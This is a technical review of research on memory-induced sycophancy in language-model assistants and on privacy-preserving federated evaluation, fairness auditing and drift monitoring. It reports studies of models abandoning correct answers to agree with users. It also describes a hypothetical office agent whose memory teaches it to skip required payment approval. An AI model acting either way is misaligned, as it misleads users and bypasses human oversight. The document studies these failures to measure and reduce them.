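Memory can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without any change to its weights. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 moral questions that it could already answer correctly, along with a record of an earlier conversation in which a user had defended the wrong answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 6% of cases when given the full conversation, and in 41% when given a commercial memory system's notes on it. An operator who tested the model without memory would have missed these errors.

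### From a conversation to a prompt

A typical memory system works in three steps, which Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write as

$$M = \text{Extract}(\mathcal{D}), \qquad R(q) = \text{Retrieve}(q, M), \qquad y = G(q, R(q))$$

The system extracts short statements from past conversations and keeps them in a store $M$. When a request $q$ arrives, the system adds the related statements $R(q)$ to the prompt, and the model $G$ writes the answer $G(q, R(q))$. As the user has more conversations, $M$ grows and $R(q)$ changes, but $G$ stays the same. A test with an empty store measures $G(q, \varnothing)$, which does not change with use.

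Mem0, a commercial system, uses a language model to extract memories. Systems often retrieve memories by similarity. They turn the request and each memory into a list of numbers, then pick the memories whose numbers are closest to the request's. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), large chat assistants seem to skip this step and put all stored memories into the prompt at the start of every conversation.

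One of Bensal and colleagues' simulated users claims that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant replies that it pairs with thymine. A memory system might keep only the statement "the user believes that adenine pairs with uracil". If the user later asks which base adenine pairs with, that statement closely matches the question, but the memory doesn't include the assistant's correction.

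Most memory benchmarks would not detect this. In four that Xiang and colleagues examined, the system failed to retrieve the needed information and answered wrongly in 47% to 66% of cases. It retrieved the information but still answered wrongly in only 6% to 14%. These benchmarks mainly reward finding the right memory, so a system that recalled its users' mistakes more reliably could score just as well or better.

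### Real histories from 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks and made an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

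Each model answered under three conditions: no context, a student's full conversation history, and a short memory profile that a language model wrote from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
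| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from, which ran to tens of thousands of words. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the full history did not, so the instruction may explain part of the difference. Llama's result is less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the histories, and Jain and colleagues had to leave those out.

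Three models also became 5 to 15 points more agreeable when the added text consisted of unrelated factual and writing chats with no information about the user. A long prompt can therefore change a model's behaviour even if it contains nothing personal.

The changes in the table are regression estimates for a student who was neither a man nor liberal. The adjustments for gender and politics were not statistically significant, but 38 students may be too few to detect moderate differences.

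Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models slanted political explanations towards a student's views. Unlike agreeing with a user's conduct, this requires information about the user. Conversation history alone made no significant difference. The slant increased only when the model could infer the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

### What extraction leaves out

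The benchmark that Bensal and colleagues built, called MIST, compares memory systems with the plain conversation. It has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which crowd workers largely agreed. For each question, two language models acted out a conversation in which a user held a mistaken view and an assistant politely corrected it. The researchers then put the question to a model and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to the user's. These are the rates for the moral dilemmas:

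| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.5% with the full conversation to 4.3% with Mem0. Across both subjects, the memory systems did worse than the full conversation in 29 of 30 comparisons, the exception being MiniMax with MemOS on science.

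The most likely cause is that extraction keeps the user's view and drops the assistant's objection. Mem0 stored an average of only 1.3 statements per moral conversation. When Bensal and colleagues made the assistant argue firmly against the user instead of agreeing, the switching rate with Mem0 fell only slightly, from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, so Mem0 does record corrections as long as the user states them.

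The wording around the memories matters too. In a further test, Bensal and colleagues swapped the memories' content and the surrounding prompt independently. The table again shows how often the model switched on moral dilemmas.

| Content given to the model | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

With the minimal prompt, replacing the conversation with extracted memories adds 15 points, while keeping the conversation but presenting it as memory adds 9. Extraction is the larger cause, but models also seem to defer more to text that the prompt presents as something to remember about the user. This fits Jain and colleagues' result with profiles.

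The shortening itself is probably not the cause. When the researchers replaced the memories with summaries of the whole conversation, the switching rate on moral dilemmas averaged 57% of the rate with memories and showed no consistent trend with summary length.

Xiang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this account. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 49% of their factual questions correctly with no memory, but only 31% when it could read the full earlier dialogue, even though nothing had been extracted from it. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the text contains a correction. MIST's assistant normally objects to the mistake, while Xiang and colleagues planted misleading beliefs as natural traces of the user's experience. When MIST's assistant agreed with the user instead, the full conversation also did more damage, with a switching rate of 15.5% on moral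 dilemmas.

MIST is a severe test because the stored opinion is about the same question the model must answer. Memory also helped when the simulated user held the correct view. Models that had been wrong about a moral dilemma then switched to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases.

### Does it matter whose profile it is?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of a user's own profile from that of personal content in general. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from a model, for 953 fictional people (personas), and sent them to 14 models with different texts placed before the messages. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction.

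| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The persona's own profile | +6.97 |
| Own profile, then a long conversation by the persona | +3.53 |
| Own profile, then a long science and mathematics conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another persona's profile | Little change |
| Science and mathematics conversation alone | −1.45 |

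The persona's own profile had the largest effect, raising agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and up to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. But a personal conversation increased agreement even when it was someone else's. Social content in general seems to have a weak effect, and information about the particular user a stronger one.

Each message was written for a particular persona, so the matching profile was also the most likely to cover the same subject. The larger effect may therefore come from the profile's relevance to the message rather than from whose profile it is. For example, a gardener's profile could affect the answer to a question about soil, whoever asked it.

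In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a result that appears to conflict with the table. They took 1,000 queries that had drawn sycophantic answers and tested each under 20 personalisation conditions. At least three quarters of the personas triggered sycophancy for 57.8% of the queries, while a quarter or fewer triggered it for only 5.5%. Almost any profile seems to be enough to trigger sycophancy, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that another person's profile had very little effect.

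Part of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues' profiles state a preference that the model can agree with. They tested this by reversing the preference without changing the question, and 94.8% of the answers flipped to the opposite side. Many different profiles can therefore trigger sycophancy on the same question, each pulling the answer towards the preference it states. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, by contrast, another persona's profile would often have been irrelevant to the message.

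The 57.8% is also a share of queries that had already drawn sycophancy, so it overstates the share among all queries. For example, 10% of all queries might draw sycophancy with 90% of profiles, and the other 90% with 5% of profiles. If researchers tried each query once with a random profile and kept those that drew sycophancy, two thirds of the queries they kept would come from that 10%.

The same reasoning explains why memory looks harmless in one experiment and harmful in another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a profile cut GPT-5.4's resistance to sycophancy from 76.2 to 10.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, while retrieved memories cut it only to 72.9. They had deliberately written memories that were related to the question but did not help answer it. MIST's memories state the user's opinion on the question itself, and they changed many answers. Whether the operator calls a text a profile or a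 memory probably matters less than whether it states the user's opinion on the question.

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unrelated chats made some models more agreeable, whereas in Bhattacharjee and colleagues', a science conversation made models slightly less agreeable on average. Neither experiment was designed to explain this difference. Friendly help with writing may set a different tone from worked mathematics, and the average over 14 models could also hide increases in a few of them.

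### Why failure rates range from 4% to 97%

PersistBench reports by far the highest figures. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories followed by a neutral question, and the median model failed on 97% of the 200 sycophancy tests. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, 59%. In MIST with Mem0, its rate was 4.3% on science and 41.0% on moral dilemmas, so results for the same model can differ more than tenfold depending on the test.

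The PersistBench tests are difficult by design. An automated search generated combinations of memories and questions, kept those that most reliably misled a set of trial models, and then checked them on other models. Human reviewers judged the remaining examples realistic, but these examples are not a random sample of what users ask.

The scoring also raises the figures. Each model answered three times, and one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. If a model gives a bad answer with probability $p$, it fails the test with probability

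$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

A model that gives bad answers in half its attempts would fail 87.5% of the tests. A failure rate of 97% could result from bad answers in as few as 69% of attempts, and GPT-5.2's rate of 59% from as few as 26%. Failing a model on a test for a single bad answer makes sense if one such answer could do serious harm, but the failure rate is not the share of conversations that go wrong.

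None of these figures estimates how often memory causes sycophancy in a real product. Jain and colleagues come closest because they used real histories, but they had no access to commercial memory features and had to build their own profiles.

Newer models are not reliably safer. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed in the tests above, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% to 40.2% in MIST, and GPT-5.4 lost most of its resistance when given a profile.

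### Do stored demographic details change the answers?

Stored personal details change answers, but the evidence that they produce unfair differences between groups is still weak. Some changes are merely odd, as when a fictional retired police officer asked Claude Haiku 4.5 what GDP measures and the model added a comparison to how crime statistics measure a city's safety. Wang and colleagues also found that a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, although the right answers did not depend on who was asking.

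Missing options are more worrying, because a user can't notice them. Wang and colleagues gave the models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 personas. For each request, they pooled the suggestions made to all the personas and marked which ones would be useful to a given persona. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34% with one. Personalisation is meant to narrow the suggestions somewhat, but the persona could have used the ones left out here.

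The omissions also differed by gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies stereotypes. For each suggestion they calculate

$$\text{AER} = \text{ExcRate}(k = a) - \text{ExcRate}(k \neq a)$$

where ExcRate is the share of personas for whom the suggestion was useful but missing. The formula compares personas who have a trait, such as being female, with everyone else.

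As defined, this measure can show a difference even when the model treats both groups alike. Suppose a suggestion is useful to all older personas and half of the younger ones, and the model omits it half the time for everyone. The suggestion is then useful but missing for 50% of the older personas and 25% of the younger ones, which gives a score of 0.25. Dividing by the number of personas in each group for whom the suggestion was useful would remove this error.

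The personas compared may also differ in income, profession or stated preferences as well as gender. Wang and colleagues' test with reversed preferences shows a better method. A researcher could store two copies of a profile, differing only in whether the user is listed as "female" or "male", and compare the advice. That would isolate the effect of the stored detail, and an operator could run the test on fictional users without using real people's data.

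Jain and colleagues found no significant link between a student's gender or politics and how much the model agreed with them. This is consistent with the finding on omissions, because a model can agree equally with men and women and still recommend different things to them.

### Memories of past tasks

An agent can also store what it did, such as which steps completed a task and which failed. Researchers call it misevolution when an agent reuses this experience and gradually or suddenly becomes less safe. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by changing its weights, but here the change would come entirely from the stored experience.

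For example, a hypothetical office agent must ask for approval before it sends a payment, but a fault lets one payment through without approval. The agent records that the task succeeded and that skipping approval saved ten minutes. The next time someone requests a payment, the system retrieves this record as a relevant success, and the agent may imitate it. If it does, it stores another success of the same kind.

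Such a change could be abrupt. A system that retrieves the three most similar memories might have retrieved the same three careful examples for months, with similarity scores of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78. A new record that scores 0.81 would immediately displace the third, and a second such record could leave only one careful example among the three. The weights would be unchanged, and the agent would still ask for approval when tested with an empty memory store.

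This argument rests on how retrieval works, and the sycophancy experiments do not test it. They measure agreement, accuracy and omitted advice, not refusals of harmful requests, and Pulipaka and colleagues leave agents that use tools to future work. A direct test would give one agent a growing store of ordinary completed tasks and present the same harmful requests after every ten or twenty tasks. Repeating the requests with the store emptied would show whether the memories caused any change in refusals.

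### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to retrieve fewer memories, but this also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried retrieving only memories above a minimum similarity to the question. Raising the minimum from 0% to 60% cut the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but on questions that required a memory, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%.

Letting a second language model choose the memories had smaller drawbacks but hardly reduced sycophancy. It did reduce a related fault, in which memories from one part of a user's life affect answers about another, such as school experiences turning up in medical advice. The rate of this fault fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. The second model probably let mistaken beliefs through because a belief about a topic would ordinarily count as relevant to it.

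Changing what the system stores looks more promising. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked each one on a separate set of 1,986 questions about facts from long conversations.

| Version | Switches to the user's view, moral dilemmas | Facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's replies as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
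| Summary of the whole conversation instead | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two versions reduced sycophancy and slightly improved recall, avoiding the usual trade-off, but both have other drawbacks. To make Mem0 process the assistant's replies, the researchers labelled them as the user's words, and Mem0 then often recorded the mistake and its correction as a single contradictory opinion of the user's. The summaries can't be updated, so they would pile up and begin to conflict as a user's circumstances changed. The recall test also measures memory for facts, not whether the assistant still adapts its tone or recommendations as well as before.

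Instructions can be more precise than a general warning. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve a prompt based on the models' failures. The resulting prompt instructs the model to judge how relevant each memory is and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. It balanced safety and usefulness better than a prompt written from the scoring rules. Instructing the model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary also reduced the failures, but it reduced helpful personalisation too.

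Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personal remarks in some models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. The remedy did much less to reduce sycophancy or the omission of useful suggestions. GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, and the share of useful suggestions it mentioned rose from 39% to 45%. When it had no personal information, the figures were 99.5 and 87%. An operator who checked only for irrelevant personal remarks would greatly overestimate how well the remedy worked.

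## What can be measured across a fleet without seeing users' data?

An operator can measure the average score, the spread across clients and the gaps between groups without seeing anyone's data. This requires clients to compute their share of these figures honestly. A fault must also affect a large enough group to stand out from the noise added to protect privacy, so one that affects only five users will usually go undetected.

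Oh and Bui call for future research on audits that assess fairness, calibration and alignment "from aggregate signals alone". Simple arithmetic is already enough to do much of this.

### Federated evaluation step by step

In federated evaluation, the operator sends the test to the clients instead of collecting their data. Suppose every user's assistant has its own adapter and memory. Testing the base model would miss whatever these have changed, so the test must run where they are stored:

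1. The operator sends each client a probe set, which is a fixed list of test prompts, and a scorer, which is a program that grades the answers.
2. The client puts the prompts to its personalised assistant and to the baseline model.
3. The scorer grades both sets of answers on the device.
4. The client works out a few numbers, such as its average score and the change from the baseline.
5. Secure aggregation adds up the clients' numbers, and the operator sees only the totals.

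The client must keep the test prompts out of the assistant's memory and training data, or the test will change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

Clients can also test a model on their own data. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) tested next-word prediction this way on a Google phone keyboard. Each phone set aside a fifth of its stored text for testing. It tested the shared model on that text, fine-tuned the model on the rest, tested it again and reported the results. The shared model correctly predicted 16.6% of words on average. The best fine-tuning settings raised this to 19.0%, while the worst lowered it by 1.9 points.

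The server also plotted how the changes varied between users. In one comparison, the average gain was 1.8 points with slow training and 1.5 with fast training. But 39% of users gained at least 2 points with fast training, compared with 29% with slow training, and fast training also caused more large losses. An operator who saw only the averages would have chosen slow training without knowing about either difference.

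Wang and colleagues propose that a phone should use its personalised model only if it passes a test on the phone's own data. This is a sensible safeguard, but it catches only the problems the test measures. For example, a test of word prediction would not detect that a model had become ruder or less safe. The phones in their system also sent individual reports to the server, which is less private than step 5. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) describes another live system in which devices compute accuracy and other measures and send them to a server for aggregation.

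Scoring a language model's answers is harder than counting correct words, because the scorer may have to be a language model too. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that models small enough for a phone give poorer results and can slow the phone down. An operator could instead run a larger scorer on sealed server hardware, to which clients upload the answers in encrypted form.

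### The spread across clients from two sums

The standard deviation across clients seems to require every client's score, but two sums and the number of clients are enough. If client $k$ has score $s_k$ and there are $K$ clients, then

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k^2 - \bar{s}^2}$$

Each client sends its score and the square of its score, and secure aggregation adds up each of them. Take the earlier example in which 95% of clients score 0.91 and 5% score 0.75. With 1,000 clients, the scores add up to 902 and their squares to 814.82. The mean is 0.902, which looks healthy, and the standard deviation is

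$$\sqrt{0.81482 - 0.902^2} \approx 0.035$$

Half of the clients scoring 0.937 and the other half 0.867 would give the same two sums, but that would be a much less serious problem. A histogram distinguishes the two cases. Each client sends a 1 for the band that contains its score and a 0 for every other band. The totals show 950 clients between 0.9 and 1 and 50 between 0.7 and 0.8, but not which clients are in each band.

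Chance also creates spread in clients' scores. If each client tests the model on 100 examples of its own and the model has a 90% chance of getting any example right, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A measured spread of 0.035 would then be little more than chance alone would produce. Giving all clients the same prompts removes the part of the spread that comes from some clients having harder examples.

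Averaging a metric across clients can also misstate its value for the whole fleet. Precision, for example, is the share of positive predictions that are right. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data. A model makes 10 positive predictions at the first, of which 9 are right, and 90 at the second, of which 45 are right. Its precision is 0.9 at the first client and 0.5 at the second, which averages 0.7, but over all 100 predictions it is only 0.54.

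Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, found that this kind of error can be large. In an image-recognition task with four participants, averaging their local results changed one precision measure by up to 0.39. Plain accuracy was correct as long as the average weighted each participant by its amount of data. They propose that participants send counts instead, which the server adds up before dividing. The results matched those on pooled data for every measure they tested. They did not test fairness gaps, but the same rule applies because those gaps are differences between ratios.

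### Fairness gaps from counts

The demographic parity gap between two groups can be calculated from only four counts per client, the approvals and rejections in each group. In the earlier example of two banks, one approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the other does the reverse. Securely summing their counts gives 100 approvals for 200 men and 100 for 200 women, so the overall gap is zero even though both banks treat the sexes differently.

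Two more numbers expose the problem. Each bank also sends its own gap, with a plus sign if it favours men and a minus sign if it favours women, and the square of that gap. The gaps are 0.20 and −0.20, which add up to 0, and the squares add up to 0.08. By the formula above, the standard deviation is 0.20. An overall gap of zero with such a large spread tells the operator that the clients' gaps are cancelling. (Small clients' gaps are partly noise, so the spread will be above zero even if the model treats everyone alike.)

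Measuring equalised odds requires eight counts, because each client must separate people by their true outcome. That outcome is usually the hard part to obtain. A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Calibration can be measured in much the same way. For each band of confidence, clients send the number of answers, the number that were right and the sum of the confidence scores. Here too, overconfidence on one client can cancel out underconfidence on another when the totals are combined, so each client should also send its own calibration error.

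Group totals also help with personal assistants, which each have only one user and so can't individually show a gap between groups. Each device can add its score to the total for its user's group. The operator then compares the groups' average scores without learning any user's score or group.

### The price of privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual scores, but the totals can still reveal them. If an operator obtains the total for 51 clients and then for 50 of the same clients, it can subtract one from the other to find the missing client's score.

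In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, the leakage of a user's data through summed model updates shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants. In one image experiment with 20 users, the leak was less than 5% of the information in a batch of one user's data. Test scores contain far less information than model updates, but an operator may collect them for much smaller groups.

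Fairness results can also leak private information. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who used published fairness figures to guess protected attributes. Without a defence, the attacker was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Differential privacy limits such attacks by adding noise to the totals. If scores lie between 0 and 1, one client can change the sum by at most 1. For ε = 1, the standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The effect on the mean depends on the size of the group:

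| Clients in the group | Typical shift in the mean | A real fall of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | Five times the noise, so easy to see |
| 5 | 0.28 | Half the noise, so impossible to distinguish from chance |

For a group of $n$ clients, the typical shift is $\sqrt{2}/(\varepsilon n)$. With about 19 clients, a fall of 0.15 is twice the typical shift. These figures assume that the operator knows the group's size and its earlier mean exactly. Noise in the earlier mean would make the comparison less precise.

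Each test needs more noise when tests are repeated under the same overall privacy guarantee. If an operator tests every week for a year and keeps the total ε at 1, the simplest accounting gives each test 1/52 of the budget, and therefore 52 times the noise of a single test that uses the whole budget. That noise would typically shift the mean of 50 clients by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better accounting reduces the noise, but the operator may still have to test less often or accept a weaker guarantee.

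A histogram uses the privacy budget efficiently because each client falls into just one band. Adding or removing a client changes only one count, so noise of 1.4 on every count is enough for ε = 1. The 50 struggling clients would show up as roughly 49 to 51. For the same reason, an operator can break results down by groups that don't overlap without using more of the budget, although the counts for each smaller group get the same amount of noise.

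The error also depends on who adds the noise. If each of 50 clients adds the full amount before sending its score, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10, and the mean typically shifts by 0.2. The fall of 0.15 would then be undetectable even in the larger group. With secure aggregation, each client can add a small share of the noise, so that only the total has the full amount. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) gives methods for computing accuracy, precision and recall under each of these arrangements, and finds the errors manageable in medium-sized and large deployments.

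### Missing groups, missing clients and false reports

An operator often doesn't know which demographic groups its users belong to. Users could enter this information on their own devices, where secure aggregation would keep it private, but many may decline. The operator could also guess from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each, the measured gap is 60% of the true one, so a gap of 0.15 would appear as 0.09.

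Measuring the spread in performance across clients requires no demographic data. The spread can show that some clients are doing badly, even when the operator doesn't know what they have in common.

Clients that don't take part can also distort the results. Suppose 80% of the clients that score 0.91 complete the test, but only 20% of those that score 0.75 do, perhaps because they have older phones. Of the original 1,000 clients, 760 that score 0.91 and 10 that score 0.75 remain. The low-scoring clients now make up 1.3% of the results instead of 5%, and the standard deviation falls from 0.035 to 0.018.

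The devices that respond to a test may not represent the whole fleet. Google's keyboard test, like its training, used only phones that were idle and charging. In their survey of privacy and fairness, Chen and colleagues describe how federated training becomes biased when devices drop out or when the server gives priority to clients that speed up training. The same selection would bias a test. An operator can partly correct for it by comparing response rates across device types and countries and giving more weight to clients from under-represented groups. This helps only if the clients that respond resemble the others in their group.

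Changes in who takes part can also look like changes in the model. If clients with poorly performing models leave the federation, average performance rises even though no client's model has improved. Measuring each client's change from its own baseline avoids this error, at least for the clients that remain.

Some clients may also report false scores. A hospital might want to hide poor results, or a faulty device might send wrong values. A client that reports a score of 10 instead of 0.6 raises the mean of 50 clients by 0.19, and secure aggregation prevents the operator from seeing which client did it. A cryptographic range proof can stop this by showing that a hidden score lies between 0 and 1. A client can still report 1 instead of 0.6, which raises the mean of 50 clients by 0.008 but the mean of five by 0.08.

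*ZKP-FedEval* (2025) proposes a stronger check for the evaluation step. Clients show that their results meet a set threshold using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. But even a perfect proof of the calculation doesn't establish that the test data are genuine. A client could choose easy examples and correctly prove that the model did well on them.

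### What does "verifiable fairness" verify?

Ali and colleagues claim to provide the first verifiable fairness guarantees for federated learning. Their protocol is a useful way to compute a fairness gap privately, but it does not prove that the gap is correct.

Each participant counts its positive and negative decisions for two groups, adds noise to the four counts and encrypts them. The server can add the encrypted counts without decrypting them. A set number of participants must then cooperate to decrypt the totals, which give the demographic parity gap. Banks could use this to find their joint gap without showing one another their figures.

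To catch cheating, each participant also publishes a sealed version of its count and a proof that the count lies between zero and the number of its records. By checking the proofs, the other participants confirm that every count is within its range and that the total matches the sealed counts.

A range proof checks only that a reported count falls within a permitted range, so a false count within that range passes. Suppose a bank approves 62 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. If it reports 62 approvals and 38 rejections for both groups, every count is within range, and the gap in approval rates appears to be zero instead of 0.20. Ali and colleagues state that their protocol must detect participants who submit false statistics, but a range proof cannot detect false counts like these.

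The proofs are also meant for the other participants, so a customer or regulator gets no independent evidence and has to trust that most participants are honest and that the coordinator follows the rules. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) publish a masked record of training on a blockchain so that anyone can check whether the server combined the updates correctly. But a server can combine updates correctly and still produce an unfair model, so this doesn't verify fairness either.

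The privacy claims also need checking. As printed, the version of the protocol with range proofs returns the exact total, without the noise that the privacy guarantee depends on. In addition, the noise in the combined result shrinks as participants join in the privacy proof, but grows in the accuracy proof. The accuracy proof is right for a sum of independent noise, so the stated ε may be too optimistic.

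In an experiment with intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, training the model to reduce the demographic parity gap between white and non-white patients lowered that gap from 0.231 under federated averaging to 0.031. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. Verification only measured the gap. The hospitals reported honestly, so the experiment gives no evidence that the protocol would catch one that did not.

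### Private analysis of real conversations

A probe set can reveal only the faults its authors thought to test for. Analysing real conversations can reveal others, and several AI companies have built systems that do this without showing the conversations to staff.

Anthropic's Clio system uses a language model to summarise each conversation and leave out private details. It then groups similar summaries into a hierarchy of clusters, so an analyst can move from a broad topic to a narrower one. According to *Urania* (2025), which describes a Google system built on the same idea, researchers have applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people use Claude for.

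Clio relies on the language model to remove private details and has no formal privacy guarantee. Urania adds one by selecting keywords and forming clusters with differential privacy, then writing its summaries from common keywords. Private details should therefore stay out of the summaries even if the language model fails to remove them. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania to study how people use Google's image generator, and explains that the researchers could not have done the work if it had required looking at users' images.

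Cheu and colleagues describe the system behind what Google calls provably private insights. It uses the same kind of sealed hardware and public log as Google's newer training system. A language model inside the hardware can sort each upload into a category, and the analyst receives only noisy counts. Google has put the system into production.

A device uploads data only if the log lists the system's software and the permitted programs, so outsiders can check which programs may read the data and whether the results must include noise. They still have to trust the maker of the hardware, and the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through clues such as the length of an encrypted file. The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately. At ε = 1 per upload, the formal guarantee for someone who makes 30 uploads could be as weak as ε = 30, which is practically meaningless.

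Operators could use these systems to look for silent failures if they asked the right questions. For example, a language model could label each conversation by whether the assistant agreed with a false claim, and the operator could track the rate from month to month. Williams and colleagues' results with gullible users suggest that removing personal details first might weaken this check. A model that reads the whole conversation inside sealed hardware has an advantage here over one that reads a cleaned summary.

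Rare faults are a further difficulty. Systems that discover categories from private data must suppress the smallest ones, because a category with one member could identify a person. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, use the threshold

$$\tau = 1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\delta$ is the small allowance in the privacy guarantee and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, a category needs a noisy count of about 49. If dangerous advice appears in one conversation out of 2,000, the operator needs about 97,000 conversations before the category is likely to appear. Searching five features at three levels of detail divides both the privacy budget and δ into 15 parts, which raises the requirement to about 410,000.

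An operator that names a category in advance avoids the threshold and has only the noise to deal with. Chen and colleagues therefore also have a language model suggest categories that the private search may have missed.

The SHIP paper points out that clusters don't show how features occur together. Clio or Urania might reveal that many people discuss gambling, but not whether bad advice about gambling goes mostly to one age group. SHIP produces an artificial table that approximately preserves such combinations. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, it answered factual questions about the data correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best alternative. It did less well on questions about long sequences of changing topics, which could matter for problems that develop over a conversation.

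OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) uses names as a substitute for missing demographic data. The researchers had ChatGPT answer the same requests for users whose names suggested different genders or ethnic groups. A language model then compared the answers, so the researchers did not have to read private chats. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype.

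This is a good test of whether a name changes the answer, because everything else stays the same, so it misses gaps that arise because groups write differently or ask about different things. It also requires a company to hold the conversations and be able to rerun the model. If the adapters and memories stay on users' devices, the comparison has to run there too.

### What European law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime and checking that it still complies with the Act. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary chat assistant is generally not classed as high-risk.

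Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. An example would be a hiring tool that learns from the decisions of recruiters who follow its recommendations.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

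The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it sets no maximum fairness gap. Ali and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they write that it requires these systems to demonstrate compliance with fairness requirements. The Act also does not prescribe a way to monitor a system whose data stay with its clients. Federated evaluation could supply much of the performance data, but a provider that found a large gap would probably need more than totals to explain it.

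## What can weights and agents' outputs reveal about drift?

Weights can show that an adapter resembles earlier adapters that made a model unsafe, and repeated tests of agents' outputs can detect drift of a few percentage points. Both methods work best on kinds of drift the operator has anticipated. An operator with a large fleet can also detect shifts far too small to see in any one agent, but only if it controls the errors that affect all its agents at once.

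### Projecting a weight change on a known direction

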